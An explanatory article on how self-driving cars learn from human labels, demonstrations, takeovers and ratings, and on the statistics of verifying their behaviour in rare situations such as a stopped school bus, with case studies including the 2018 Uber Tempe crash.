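# Training self-driving cars with human feedback, and checking how they behave in rare situations

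## How a self-driving car learns, and what checking it means

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for part or all of a journey. The software uses data from cameras, often together with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and much of it consists of neural networks. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. People supply a large share of the examples by labelling images, driving while the car records them, taking the wheel when the software errs, and scoring its manoeuvres.

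Developers can quickly collect examples from ordinary roads, but they get few from situations that a car meets once in hundreds of thousands of miles. In some of these rare situations, a wrong move can kill. Developers therefore have to train the car on human judgement that hardly covers such situations, and then find out what the car will do in them before it carries passengers.

How much an error matters depends partly on whether a person is ready to take over. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the American road-safety regulator, uses the levels of automation defined by the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed together, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. A Level 3 system drives the car in some circumstances, with a person ready to take back control on request.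 A Level 4 system does all the driving within a limited domain, and nobody on board needs to be ready to take over. When a Level 2 system makes a mistake, an alert driver takes control from the software, which is called a takeover. At Level 4, the same mistake continues unless another part of the system catches it.

### A stopped school bus

Suppose a car is driving along a four-lane street with no central divider. A school bus has stopped on the far side, facing the car. Its red lights are flashing, and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended. Two children are standing at the kerb.

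Engineers have traditionally split the car's task into four parts. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the road, its users and their signals. Here, the description includes a school bus stopped forty metres ahead with its lights flashing and its arm out, and two small pedestrians. Perception needs several frames to establish that the lights are flashing, because a single image may catch them dark. Prediction estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds, and should give some weight to a child running across. Planning picks a path and a speed, in this case to stop short of the bus and wait. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. An early mistake affects every later part. If the description contains the bus but no active signals, the car will drive past even if the planner works perfectly.

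*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the advantages and disadvantages of separate modules. Each module has a clear technical objective, and engineers can trace a failure to its source, for example by checking whether perception missed the stop arm. The problems arise in the connections between modules. A perception team may spend months improving a detection score that has little effect on planning, and any information the interface doesn't include is lost. If the description passed to the planner has no field for a stop arm, the planner can't use that information, even if the camera captured the arm clearly.

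Developers address that problem with an end-to-end model, a single trained network or a chain of networks trained together that turns sensor data into driving output. Guan and colleagues apply the term to any system that developers optimise as a whole for the final driving task, even if it keeps intermediate stages. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 140 million parameters that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. It combines data from seven cameras and lidar into a shared bird's-eye view of the scene. Separate output branches use this view to detect objects, predict their motion, draw a map and plan. The planning branch proposes 32 possible paths, each six seconds long, and gives each a confidence score. The car follows the highest-scoring path for a tenth of a second before the whole calculation starts again. The policy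 is the engineers' term for the learned function that maps what the car perceives to a path, or directly to steering and braking.

An end-to-end design avoids problems at the connections between modules, but it can be harder to interpret. The robotaxi company Waymo warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a network running straight from pixels to steering gives little insight into how it reached a decision. Waymo also found large collections of small modules unmaintainable. It has a stake in criticizing both approaches because it uses a different one, a few large models with a separate onboard check on each planned path. Its point about interpretability still stands, and it matters for checking because an engineer who cannot see that a network missed the stop arm has to infer it from how the car drove.

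### Imitation, reinforcement and reward

Imitation learning trains the policy to do what a person did in the same situation. Each recording pairs sensor data with the path the driver took over the next few seconds, and training adjusts the network until its path is close to the driver's. At the school bus, the recorded speed falls to zero and stays there. The method has a well-known weakness, which Guan and colleagues trace through the field's history. Once the policy strays a little from what the drivers did, it reaches states that the recordings seldom contain, and its errors compound. A car that brakes a second late at the bus is closer and faster than any careful driver in the data, so the data contains no example of how to recover.

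In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less. Because the policy crashes often while it is learning, developers train it mostly in simulation. Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning has played a smaller part in end-to-end driving than imitation has. They see it as a complement to imitation, most useful where other road users react to the car or where the policy has to recover from its own mistakes.

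The number is the reward, and what the car learns depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the car earns one point per metre driven over a fixed period and loses 10,000 points for a collision (the figures are invented). Waiting thirty seconds at the bus instead of driving at 35 miles an hour loses it about 470 points. If driving past carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a child, the collision penalty averages only 10 points, so training will favour driving past. A penalty for passing a stopped school bus would fix that, but someone has to think of it first. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for many real problems a valid reward function is as hard to define as the problem is to solve. That is the main reason for asking people to judge behaviour instead of writing the formula by hand.

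### What people tell the learner

Labels are the simplest form of human feedback. For example, a worker draws a box around a school bus in an image and marks its stop arm as extended. Such labels teach the car's perception system to recognize what is present, but they don't show what the car should do.

A demonstration (a recording of a person driving, used as an example to copy) does contain that information, but only one answer per scene. A recording of a driver stopping for the bus doesn't show whether stopping five metres sooner would have been just as good, or how bad it would have been to creep past. It doesn't show why the driver stopped either. If the car in front also stopped, the network may link the stop to that car and not to the flashing lights.

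Takeovers happen while the software is driving, so they point to situations it may handle badly. The cars that Ren and colleagues studied save the 30 seconds on either side of each takeover, and the cleaned logs contained 11,162 segments. In the raw logs, navigation and lane changes accounted for 69 per cent of the problems and obstacle avoidance for 22 per cent. The signal is noisy, because drivers sometimes step in too late and sometimes step in when the software's plan was good. A car with nobody at the wheel produces no takeovers. Waymo argues that supervised driving can hide novel situations, because people handle them without noticing.

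With ratings and comparisons, people judge driving instead of doing it. For *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset from Waymo (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored each of three possible five-second paths through the same scene from 0 to 10. In a preference comparison, a person says only which of two manoeuvres is better. Both methods can cover manoeuvres that nobody drove, including dangerous ones, so a rater can mark creeping past the bus as bad without anyone doing it. A comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred manoeuvre is, and the preferred one may still be poor. Developers can use these judgements to train a reward model, which then scores driving that no person has judged.

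In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless car information while it is on the road, but does not drive it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus loading students in January 2026, sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", received the answer "No" and drove on. Such advice answers one question about one scene, but if a developer stores the answer as a label for later training, any error in it is stored too.

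Some researchers use the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" broadly, in a way that could cover this whole list. Metz and colleagues cite earlier work by Jeon and colleagues that treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A demonstrator picks one path from all those open to a driver, while someone making a comparison picks one of two options. In the narrow sense, the phrase covers only ratings and comparisons, which are used to train a reward model that then guides reinforcement learning. Metz and colleagues note that pairwise preferences have become so common that many people treat them as the whole method. Labels, demonstrations, takeovers and remote advice fall outside the narrow sense, but they provide much of what a self-driving car learns from people.

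### What it means to check the result

Checking starts with a requirement, a statement of what the car must do that is precise enough for a test to show that the car has not met it. For the school bus, the requirement might be that when a stationary school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the car stops before reaching it and stays stopped until both signals have ended. Verification means showing that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that meeting those requirements makes the car behave as people need it to. A diagram from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) summarizes verification as "Did we build it right?" and validation as "Did we build the right thing?"

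The Austin car shows why both are necessary. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its signals and to remain stopped. If the requirement had been only to stop, the Austin car would have met it and then driven past the bus. Verification cannot expose that kind of fault, because the tests are based on the requirement and have the same gap. In a car with a human driver, the driver handles whatever the requirements and tests left out. *Advancing Verification and Validation for ADAS and ADS* (2025), an engineering paper, argues that traditional test methods are inadequate for highly automated systems, where the human is only a fallback or not involved at all.

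Every such claim holds only within the operational design domain, the set of places, times and conditions in which the system is approved to drive. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from BSI, the British standards body, gives SAE's definition, in which the restrictions may concern weather, geography, time of day or road features. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a driver or by minimising the risk itself. A narrow domain excludes some rare situations. For instance, a company could keep its cars off the road during the school run. But a domain is defined by conditions that someone can state in advance, and many rare situations occur without warning on approved streets in fine weather.

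### How many examples people ever see

Human feedback on rare situations is sparse. If a situation occurs q times per mile, where q is small, and people judge N miles of driving, they will see Nq examples on average. The chance that a given mile lacks the situation is about 1 − q, so the chance that all N miles lack it is about (1 − q)^N, which is very nearly e^(−Nq).

If a situation occurs once per million miles, people who judge a million miles of driving can expect to see it once, and there is a 37 per cent chance that they never see it. Few rating projects cover anywhere near that distance. If raters score 100,000 clips, each a tenth of a mile long, they cover 10,000 miles. At a minute per clip, this would take one person roughly a working year. The expected number of examples is 0.01, and the chance of seeing none is about 99 per cent.

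The calculation assumes that the judged miles are a random sample of the miles the car will drive, and that the situation occurs at a constant rate. Neither assumption is quite true. School buses cluster on certain streets at certain hours, so a fleet that mostly drives downtown in the evening will meet them less often than average. Even when the average is right, clustering raises the chance of seeing none. One per million is also only a round number. Stopped school buses are surely more common than that wherever there are schools, but a bus stopped in the far lane of a four-lane road at dawn, with other cars passing it, may not be.

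A network can sometimes cope with situations it has never met, so counting the examples in its training data is not enough to predict its behaviour. A car trained without a single school bus might still stop for a large vehicle with red lights. But the evidence is discouraging for at least one kind of rare scene, road works. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 2,201 road-work scenes from dashcam videos and tested planners that had trained on a million scenarios from a standard driving dataset. The planners received the positions of objects directly, so poor perception could not explain the results. When the other traffic replayed its recorded movements, three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, a rule-based planner scored 53, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored 57.5. All of them fell short on the lane changes that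 temporary layouts require. Ghosh and colleagues see those layouts as the main difficulty and suggest that learned planners would benefit from training data that covers them better.

Developers can search driving logs for rare situations instead of sampling at random. Xu and colleagues ran an automated search over 6,391,012 miles of logs, and 6,888 of those miles matched their criteria for rare and difficult scenes. Human reviewers then kept about 30 per cent of the matches, which left 0.03 per cent of the original distance, or some two thousand miles. If a situation is on the search list, people can see in those two thousand miles what it took six million to find. The search doesn't help with a situation that nobody thought to look for. If one occurs once per million miles, the full logs would hold about six examples, but the two thousand miles that people keep would be expected to hold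 only 0.002, assuming the search picks out such scenes no more often than any other mile. The published criteria include cyclists losing control, animals on the road and emergency vehicles blocking the way, but not a stopped school bus. The search might still have found one through an open-ended category, for which the team used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects.

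## Labelling what the sensors see

After a search finds a stopped school bus, someone has to mark where the bus is and what its signals are doing before a perception network can learn from the recording. Labellers sort everything they mark into a set of categories called a class list. KITTI, a German street dataset from 2012 that researchers still use as a benchmark, has classes for cars, vans, trucks, pedestrians, sitting persons, cyclists and trams, plus a miscellaneous class. It also has "don't care" regions, parts of an image in which nobody labelled individual objects.

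The labeller draws a box around each object. In a camera image the box is a rectangle, and in lidar data it is a block with a position, length, width, height and heading. A track links one object's boxes from frame to frame under a single identity number, which gives the network examples of motion. Attributes record the object's state, such as whether a bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Flashing has to be an attribute of the track, because a labeller who judged each frame alone would mark the same bus as active in some frames and inactive in others.

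During training, the network outputs boxes with a probability for each class, and a formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the labels. A common loss for the class is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the labelled class. For an object labelled "bus", the loss is 0.11 if the network assigned "bus" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigned 0.1. A second term grows as the predicted box moves away from the drawn one. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over all objects.

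When a label is missing, this process penalizes the detector for a correct detection. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, but the labellers overlooked that person. Training then treats "background" as the correct answer for that part of the image, and the network gave "background" a probability of at most 0.1. The loss is therefore at least 2.30, and training makes the network less likely to report a similar shape as a pedestrian.

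Some objects are hard even for people to classify. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four public datasets with a procedure that records disagreement. Three people in turn marked every possible object with a dot, each adding what the others had missed, and two people drew or corrected its box. At least eleven people then chose a class, and their votes became a soft label, in which eight votes out of eleven for "pedestrian" give a probability of 0.73. Ambiguous objects went back for more votes, in some cases up to 44.

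Eleven answers per box give only a rough estimate of the vote share. In an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrian labels, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the vote shares, using a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. With eleven answers per box, the interval was 0.41 wide on average. Collecting an average of 48 answers narrowed it to 0.24, but took about two minutes of human work per box.

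### When a model proposes the labels

A fleet records too many objects for people to spend two minutes labelling each one, so developers have a large model propose labels and people check them. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 20,000 clips from the logs of Motional, a robotaxi company. Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked objects in the camera images, and an offline program produced three-dimensional boxes and tracks from lidar. The team matched the two sets by geometry and gave no 3D position to objects whose match was doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro then explained each driving decision and rated the alternatives as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

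Before correction, reviewers agreed with 84.69 per cent of the decision labels and 76.11 per cent of the risk ratings of alternatives, so nearly a quarter of those ratings needed correcting or discarding. Huang and colleagues relied on geometric checks for the objects and their positions, and don't report how often people agreed with those labels.

A proposed label can influence the person checking it. Penquitt and colleagues asked people to classify the same objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the suggested class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points. The effect was 6 points in Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and absent in KITTI, so it seems to depend on how easy the objects are to tell apart.

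Nothing prompts a reviewer who sees only proposed boxes to add one that is missing, either. Software can look for missing boxes by comparing a detector's output with the existing labels. But the best methods in the 2025 study missed up to 66 per cent of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. In the 2026 study, the best method for Cityscapes found 44 per cent of the errors at its best setting, and only 28 per cent of its warnings pointed to real errors.

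Labelling errors that reviewers miss go into the next network's training data. Random mistakes do limited damage, because correct labels on similar objects outweigh them. An automatic labeller, however, tends to repeat its mistakes on similar views. In an invented example, 1,000 school buses have their stop arms out, and 250 of them are photographed with the arm edge-on. The labeller misses the arm in 200 of the edge-on views, and reviewers correct half of those. The labels are now 90 per cent right overall, but 40 per cent of the edge-on examples are still labelled as having no arm. If developers use a network trained on these labels to label the next batch of recordings, the error carries over into the new labels.

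### Wrong and missing labels

Labels drawn entirely by people have large gaps too. Experts who checked 600 KITTI images for Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels missed 41.5 per cent of the visible objects. In 500 Cityscapes images, 11.1 per cent were missing. The KITTI figure includes objects in the "don't care" regions, which the original labellers left out on purpose. Most of the missing objects were also small. Across all the relabelled KITTI images, 22,710 boxes were missing, but only 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and had at least 80 per cent of the votes for their class. The problem is therefore much smaller for large, clear objects, although a fast car has to react to some objects while they still look small.

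The undercount was worst for sitting persons, one of the rarest classes. Their number rose from 40 to 229 in the part of KITTI that the team set aside for testing, while the total number of objects rose by 72 per cent. Some of that increase may come from a change of definition, since KITTI had no published labelling rules and the team had to write its own. The 2025 study found that at least 18 per cent of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed.

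Detectors seem to learn these omissions. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average precision of 78.5 when the team tested it against the original labels. (Average precision is a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.) Against the completed labels it scored 27.3, and two other detectors trained the same way fell to a similar level. Part of the drop must come from the added objects being small and hard for any detector to find, but the original labels had also trained these detectors to treat many such objects as background.

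A label can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at motorway speed moves three metres. If a labeller fits the box to points from one moment and the dataset gives it the timestamp of another, the box is ahead of the car or behind it. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated corrected positions for ten sequences from each of three datasets, including the public Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. The original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the fastest in that dataset, so its typical error is probably smaller.

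To see whether this mattered, the team added random errors of the estimated size to Argoverse 2's test labels. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a bigger change than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method.

### Too few examples

Even perfect labels cannot help much with an object that hardly appears. KITTI's original training labels include 22,923 cars (73 per cent of the total) and 182 sitting persons (0.6 per cent). If every object counts equally in the loss, the network can do badly on sitting persons and the loss will barely rise. Developers can give rare classes more weight, but that does not add any new people, postures or street corners to the training data.

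One remedy is to search the fleet's recordings for more examples, as Xu and colleagues did for Waymo's dataset. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score 30-second clips of front-camera video from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72 per cent of them as rare or challenging. That figure doesn't measure how many rare or challenging clips scored below 5.

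Under the selection rule, a clip qualified only if the unusual object or event made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lane. This keeps out much irrelevant footage, but it would also exclude footage of a car driving past a school bus's stop arm without reacting, which is the kind a developer most needs. Developers can also record an object deliberately, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin.

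Another remedy is to generate data. In *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) list methods that rearrange objects in real lidar scans and others that create images from text, and they warn of a considerable gap between purely synthetic simulators and real roads. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with real video of a rare event from a single front camera, such as a dashcam, and generate the side and rear views that a driving model would need. Their system estimates the camera's path and projects the visible parts of the scene into the missing views. A video generator then fills in the rest one camera at a time, using neighbouring views to keep the scene consistent.

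The team used this data to fine-tune Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a driving path, and tested it on 53 simulated rare events, running each twice. The simulator's driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, and the collision rate fell from 58.8 per cent to zero. Real recordings from all the cameras gave a score of 0.764, so the generated views were nearly as useful. However, most of the improvement seems to have had little to do with rare events, since fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories alone apparently brought the score to 0.716 and the collision rate to 11.1 per cent.

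More synthetic data did not always help either. When Liu and colleagues added views generated from Waymo's rare-event videos, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They attribute the fall to a mismatch between the Waymo videos and the intersections in the test. The average stayed at 0.748, and the collision rate rose to 5.6 per cent. The collision rates are imprecise. With no collisions in 53 events, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent. The published figures of 5.6 and 11.1 per cent match one and two collisions out of 18, so they may come from an even smaller sample.

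A generated side view is also partly a guess. If a child stood beside the bus but outside the dashcam's field of view, the resulting training example may show an empty kerb where the child was.

### An object that fits no class

A network with a fixed class list can only sort an unfamiliar object into one of the listed classes or treat it as background. Some lists include an "other" class, but this helps only if the rest of the software handles it sensibly. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows what can happen when it doesn't.

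The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept changing how it classified her.

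| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
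| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

To predict a path, the software combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was usually to continue along it. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly restarted its prediction despite having several seconds of measurements of something moving sideways towards the car's lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

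The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but doing so might not have been enough. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to rely on their measured speed and continuously classify them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The car had enough time to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles an hour takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The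 car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. More labelled images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have fixed the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber changed that rule after the crash.

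### What 49 out of 50 proves

Suppose a test set contains 50 examples of a rare object, and a detector finds 49. Its detection rate is 98 per cent. To find the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, look for the true rate p at which a result of 49 or better would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p^50 + 50p^49(1 − p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.894.

The upper end is the detection rate p at which the detector would find 49 or fewer of the 50 objects only 2.5 per cent of the time, so 1 − p^50 = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.9995. The result is therefore consistent with a detector that misses anywhere from about one object in nine to one in two thousand. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 99 per cent would require the detector to find about 300 such objects in a row. These figures assume that the examples are independent, and fifty frames of the same bus are closer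 to one example than to fifty.

An average over all objects can hide complete failure on a rare class. In the part of KITTI set aside for testing, the original labels contain 40 sitting persons among 8,008 objects. Missing all 40 would lower a detector's overall detection rate by only half a percentage point. Many benchmarks average over classes instead, which gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. But with 80 classes, as in COCO, total failure on one of them lowers the average by at most 1.25 points. If the stop arm is labelled as an attribute and not a class, a detector can get a full score for finding the bus even if it misses the arm.

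The test labels also miss some objects, which can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the labellers missed an object, a detector that also misses it is not penalised, while one that finds it is marked as raising a false alarm. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that searches for whatever classes a user names in text, scored 29.2 on KITTI's original labels and 39.4 on the completed ones. Penquitt and colleagues think many of its apparent false alarms were real objects. Their own labels still leave out objects that annotators could not assign to any listed class.

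In the example of the 50 rare objects, suppose there were really 60, and both the labellers and the detector missed the other ten. The measured rate would still be 98 per cent, but the true rate on those images would be 49 out of 60, or 82 per cent. That is well below the bottom of the confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of examples but not for objects that nobody labelled.

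## Learning control from human driving and takeovers

A detector that finds every stop arm doesn't tell the car to stop. The policy has to learn that from examples of driving. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective as

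π̂ = arg min over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d*

Here s is a state (the car's surroundings and its own motion), and d* is the distribution of states that human drivers visit. The loss ℓ grows with the gap between what the policy π does in a state and what the driver did. In practice, engineers average the loss over all recorded frames.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which describes experiments in an open-source simulator, reports that a policy trained on only about seven minutes of manual driving followed the road, although about one run in ten ended in a collision. The failures clustered in situations with few demonstrations. The author released no runs or data from that stage, so nobody else can check the figures.

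### Why small errors compound

The objective only measures errors in states that human drivers visited, so it doesn't capture how errors compound once the policy leaves those states.

Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that drivers visit, and drives for T steps. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, and adding this up over the whole drive gives about εT²/2 wrong steps. The formal bound, which Ross and Bagnell proved in an earlier paper, has the same shape:

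J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of a drive in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and π* is the human driver.

The cost grows more slowly if the policy trains on states that it reaches itself. Let ε now be its error rate in those states, and suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the human driver takes control straight afterwards. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

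If the driver can put a mistake right within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second takes 300 steps in 30 seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the first bound allows 0.001 × 300² = 90 extra mistakes, and the second, with u = 1, allows 0.001 × 300 = 0.3. The 90 is only an upper limit. If the policy errs at exactly this rate and never recovers from its first mistake, it will take about 41 wrong steps on average, which is still more than a hundred times 0.3. The average is below 90 because 74 per cent of drives contain no mistake.

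The comparison makes the second approach look easier than it is. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach when the states include all the awkward positions that the policy's mistakes put the car in. Also, u is not always small. If the car is already sliding on ice towards a child, even an excellent driver may be unable to recover. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

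Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved a bound that grows only linearly with T. The bound requires a policy that is trained on the −ln p loss that detectors use for classes, applies the same network at every step, and can in principle match the expert exactly.

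The result is worse for continuous actions such as steering and braking. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. This holds for any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy without randomness. The proof uses systems built to be difficult, so it doesn't predict how fast a real car's errors grow.

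They also found ways to reduce the problem. One is to record demonstrations that cover a wide range of states, and another is action chunking, in which the policy executes a short sequence of actions before using new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. Action chunking is risky in traffic because a child can step out in the middle of a sequence. The production model that Ren and colleagues studied avoids that risk by replanning every tenth of a second.

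### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's own remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. A person drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and engineers record the states it reaches.
3. The person gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
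5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best in validation.

In early rounds, a human driver can control the car part of the time so a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 frames. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person drove nearly the same lap each time and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

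On a public road, step 2 means letting an unfinished policy drive, and step 3 means asking someone for the right steering angle while they aren't steering. A 2019 variant, HG-DAgger, avoids the second problem by letting the person take control whenever they choose and training on what they then do. *TakeAD* (2025) combines DAgger rounds on expert takeovers with a preference loss, which trains the policy to favour the expert's behaviour over its own. According to Ren and colleagues, the takeovers came from simulation.

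DAgger finds situations that are rare in human driving but common in the policy's driving, such as being half a metre too close to the kerb. It doesn't make stopped school buses more frequent, so if a route has none, the policy won't meet one in any round.

### Learning the wrong cause

A policy can also copy its demonstrators accurately for the wrong reason, a problem known as causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives an example in which two policies learn from the same camera images, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. The other policy's images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. As *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains, a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the two occur together in every recording. When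 the policy drives alone, nobody has braked yet, so the light is off and the car continues towards the hazard.

A car's recent motion carries the same information as a dashboard light, so a policy can make this mistake even without the light. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds while the car records ten frames a second. A policy that repeats the previous action will match the driver on 29 of the 30 braking frames. It misses only the most important frame, when the braking starts.

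Tests on recorded driving can rank a worse driving policy above a better one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in which policies given a history of the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than policies without the history, but drove worse.

Developers have tried several remedies. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists ChauffeurNet, an early imitation system whose developers randomly removed the car's past motion during training, and RAD, which uses reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to designs that give the planner direct access to the car's own motion, which lets it plan without using the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open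 challenge, and notes that models have achieved competitive driving scores using only the car's motion and navigation instructions.

### Turning a takeover into training data

When a driver takes control, the log contains both what the software was doing and what the driver did instead. Treating the whole recording as a demonstration trains the model on the software's mistake as well as the driver's correction. The model learns to predict the next six seconds of driving, so two seconds before the takeover, its target is two seconds of the mistake followed by four seconds of correction. A policy that imitates this target learns to make the mistake and correct it two seconds late.

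Ren and colleagues tried to work out what the car should have done earlier. For each moment, they took the deployed model's 32 planned paths and made three random variations of each. They also shifted the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. An earlier correction isn't always better. In two of their four illustrated examples, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area, because a turn that suits one point on a curved ramp can hit the kerb if the car makes it sooner.

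A second network then scored all these candidates. During ordinary driving and after takeovers, it learned to prefer the candidate closest to what the car did. In the six seconds before a takeover, that signal had a tenth of its usual weight, and training also lowered the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives. A candidate replaced the recorded path as the training target only within those six seconds, and only if it scored clearly higher. This happened in about 34 per cent of the cases sampled. Without these limits, the replacement rate rose to 78 per cent and the resulting policy did slightly worse.

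To test the result, the team reconstructed scenes from other takeover logs and let each policy drive through them. The deployed model succeeded in 70.9 per cent of 587 scenes. Direct imitation of the takeover recordings raised this to 75.3 per cent, and the revised targets raised it to 81.6 per cent. The largest gain was in left turns across oncoming traffic, where the success rate went from 42.6 to 72.3 per cent. Direct imitation made the model slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles against oncoming traffic. The obstacle result is weak evidence, since successes fell only from 20 to 19 in 49 scenes. Even with the revised targets, the model passed only 25 of those 49.

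The reported checks covered valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. A car that drove past a school bus without hitting anyone could presumably pass them.

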